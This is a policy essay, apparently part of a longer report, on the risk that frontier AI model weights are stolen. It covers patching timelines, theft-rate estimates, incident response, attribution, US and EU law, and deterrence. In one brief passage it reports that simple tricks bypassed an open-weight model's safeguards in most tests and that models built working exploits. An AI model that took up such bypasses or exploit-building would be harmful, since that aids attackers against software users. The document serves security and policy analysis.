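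The lead lasted about five months. In July, the best Chinese open-weight model still scored 32.2% on a set of hacking tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Then Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

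Blanco also cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. That is mildly reassuring, but spies typically go unnoticed for longer than a month, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used.

Five months is a short time for repairs. Anthropic reported that a serious open-source flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and Verizon reported a median of 43 days to install a patch everywhere. Together these steps take about two months, leaving three to find the flaw, check it and reach the right person. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards getting them fixed.

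A theft during those months would have ended the buffer early, but only with respect to the thief. If a buffer lasts B years and thefts occur at a rate of λ a year, defenders can expect to work ahead of the thief for

(1 − e^(−λB)) / λ

years. With B at five months, that comes to 4.7 months at 0.3 thefts a year and 4.1 months at one theft a year. Over such a short buffer, speeding up repairs would usually help more than another improvement in secrecy.

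The programme also created a new target for theft, its list of unpublished findings. In November, Anthropic's open-source list included about 30,600 of them. Even if many are duplicates or mistakes, a thief could use such a list without running a model, much as F5's intruders could use the company's notes on unfixed flaws. A developer should guard its backlog of flaws as carefully as its weights.

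### Whether to train, keep or spread a model

A model can't be stolen before it is trained, so Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model briefly postpones the risk of its theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei could extend it if the company's progress by January is unsatisfactory.

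The delay will hardly slow AI development. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, estimated that it postpones dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that figure is slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from Anthropic's experimental rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research, which would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept following it. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes for the whole industry would postpone it by about two months.

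Those forecasts measure the pace of AI, but the benefit to weight security depends on what Anthropic fixes before training starts. If six weeks of work halved the rate of theft from 0.3 to 0.15 a year, the chance of the new model being stolen in its first year would fall from 26% to 14%. In six weeks, Anthropic could remove unnecessary access, replace keys and lower limits on outgoing data, but it could not build an isolated data centre. A state's top-priority operation would therefore probably face much the same obstacles after the six weeks as before.

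A rough rule for deciding whether to keep an existing model compares its benefits with the harm its theft would do. Suppose the model brings benefits worth b a year, its theft would do harm H, and the expected number of thefts a year is λ. Keeping it for another year makes sense only if H is less than b/λ. That limit equals 3.3 years of benefits at 0.3 thefts a year, and one year of benefits at one theft a year. A company that counts only its own losses will set H far too low for a model that could help people make weapons, which is a good reason for a government to take part in the decision.

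Deleting a model works only if the developer also destroys every backup and intermediate version, and if no thief already has a copy. Deletion may also conflict with a developer's other commitments. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Storing the weights on encrypted disks with no network connection could fulfill that commitment at much lower risk than keeping them on working servers.

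Withholding a model from the public keeps the weights on fewer machines and prevents distillation, but it also makes a stolen copy more valuable and leaves most defenders without the model. Glasswing was a reasonable compromise because partners sent requests to the model and never received the weights. The case for withholding a model weakens once an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability, because withholding it then mainly protects the developer's business.

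Each additional hosting company gives thieves another route to the weights. In the middle scenario, partners account for 0.09 thefts a year. If that risk came equally from three hosts, using only one of them for the newest model would lower the total rate from 0.3 to 0.24 thefts a year and raise the median secrecy time from 2.3 years to 2.9. The developer would have less capacity for customers, and an outage at that host would stop the service. The developer could accept both drawbacks for the first few months after training, when the weights are worth most, and add hosts later.

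### The first days after discovery

A developer that finds an intruder has to establish whether copying is still under way. If it is, staff should cut or slow the connection immediately. If the copy is complete, thoroughness matters more than speed. Staff have to clean all the infected devices at the same time, so it can be better to watch the intruder quietly until they have found every device.

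Meanwhile, investigators need to find out which versions of the model were taken, and whether the thief also took any separate modules, the software that runs the model, or the keys. If the thief took only an encrypted file, the developer should switch to a new key and destroy the old one.

The victim still has an exact copy of the stolen model, so it can run the model against the software the thief is most likely to attack and report any flaws to the makers. The thief's search won't turn up exactly the same flaws, but the two sets should overlap. Customers who rely on the model for sensitive work also need a warning and, before long, a different model, because a model is easier to attack when the attacker has its weights.

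The theft of the NSA's hacking tools shows that a timely warning can help but may not protect everyone. The agency reportedly told Microsoft about the most dangerous flaw, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool that exploited it. In May, two months after the patch was released, WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed it.

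Governments need to be told early because they can ask their intelligence agencies where the copy went. Other developers and hosting companies should know how the intruder got in, since the same group may already be inside their networks. A public announcement can wait a little longer. F5 waited about two months to disclose its breach, with the US Justice Department's approval.

### Attribution, prosecution and sanctions

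Naming the thief publicly takes longer. After the SolarWinds attack was discovered in December 2020, the US government took four months to formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service, impose sanctions and expel ten diplomats. If a stolen model's value halved every six months, it would lose 37% of its value in four months.

Prosecutors can rarely get the people responsible into court. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. The government had Linwei Ding in an American courtroom and still couldn't convince the judge that he meant to help the Chinese state. Criminal law is a more credible threat to employees, who would have to flee the country to escape it.

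Sanctions can reach companies that use what someone else stole. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly carry out or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens the country's security or economy. A Chinese cloud company that sold access to a stolen model could lose its American suppliers and customers, but sanctions would do very little to an intelligence service that ran the same model privately.

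### What the law requires

As of 5 December 2026, the main rules on frontier AI treat theft of weights quite differently.

| Rule | Status | Protecting weights | Reporting a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights | Within 15 days, if the theft results in death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish a similar framework | Within 72 hours, for largely the same incidents |
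| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders | Within five days for a serious breach, including copying of weights |

The injury condition leaves a large gap in California's law. If an intelligence service quietly copies a model, the developer can't see that anyone has been hurt, so SB 53 doesn't require a report. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 covered thefts that merely showed an increased risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought the act much closer to California's. An American developer could therefore have to tell the EU's AI Office about a theft before it has to tell California or New York.

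None of these rules sets a minimum security level such as SL3. In California, the developer chooses its own measures, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each failure to follow them. The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding and requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of those models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

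Securities law may matter more. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to Ortutay. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they judge it material to investors, unless the Attorney General approves a delay for security reasons. A company would find it hard to argue that the theft of a flagship model was immaterial.

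Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could include protecting weights. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord also supports placing independent evaluators inside companies. These evaluators could check whether a developer enforces its access rules, which a published framework can't show.

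### Deterring a thief

A state will hesitate to steal weights if it expects the punishment to outweigh the gain. But the victim first has to notice the theft and identify the thief. If the victim has a 30% chance of noticing the theft and then a 50% chance of confidently identifying the thief, the thief faces punishment only 15% of the time. The penalty would then have to be nearly seven times the value of the model to cancel the expected gain.

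The United States has had some success with agreements backed by threats. In September 2015, while the United States was threatening sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, although the decline had started a year earlier. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The agreement also didn't cover spying for national security, which is how a government would probably justify stealing a model with military uses.

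Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of deterrence in 2025. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They argued that the leading powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt. For terrorists and other rogue groups, they proposed a separate policy of denying access to chips and weights, the part of the proposal that Toner criticises.

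Critics of MAIM, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr at RAND and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubt that states could agree on what should trigger sabotage or tell when a rival had reached that point. Progress inside an AI laboratory is gradual and mostly hidden, unlike a nuclear explosion. Sabotage might also only delay a project, while risking a war.

The threat of sabotage is an even weaker deterrent once weights have been stolen, because a strike on a large data centre can interrupt training but can't destroy a finished model with copies elsewhere. A thief could run a model the size of Kimi K3 on three servers in an ordinary building. The threat might discourage a thief from using the stolen model to train a more powerful one, since that takes a large, visible cluster, but not from using the stolen model for hacking.

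MAIM also conflicts with strong weight security. Rivals who can spy on a project can see how far it has progressed, but if it is sealed inside an SL5 facility, they might assume the worst and attack early. Governments could reduce that danger by deliberately sharing limited information. Amodei says the White House has recently taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could carry a warning that a stolen model had behaved dangerously in its developer's own tests, and the thief would have reason to want that warning.

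### Preparing for a theft that nobody notices

Evicting the intruder, warning likely targets and punishing the thief all depend on discovering the theft, but patching helps even if the theft goes unnoticed. A thief who secretly copied Mythos Preview in April can no longer exploit a flaw that a Glasswing partner fixed in May. Deleting unneeded models, limiting the number of sites and filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data also work without anyone detecting the theft.

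For everything else, a developer can set a date after which it acts as though a thief has the model. At 0.3 thefts a year, the chance of a theft passes 10% after about four months. If there is a 13% chance that a thief is already inside when training ends, as in the earlier estimate, it is above 10% from the first day. A planner who considers 10% too high should therefore tell the makers of critical software, before training finishes, what the model will be able to do, since early versions already show this.

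Governments can prepare in the same way, by testing plans that rely on a technological lead. If a military programme depends on no rival having a certain AI ability for a year, its planners should check whether the programme would still work if a rival already had that ability.

A developer can also look for indirect signs of theft by checking whether its unreleased model had already found the flaw used in a new zero-day attack. One match means little, because different people and models often find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted 1,670 duplicates in Anthropic's open-source findings by November. A series of attacks on flaws that only the unreleased model had found would be much harder to explain by chance and would justify searching old access logs for a theft. It could also mean that someone had stolen the list of flaws instead of the model, so investigators would have to check for both.
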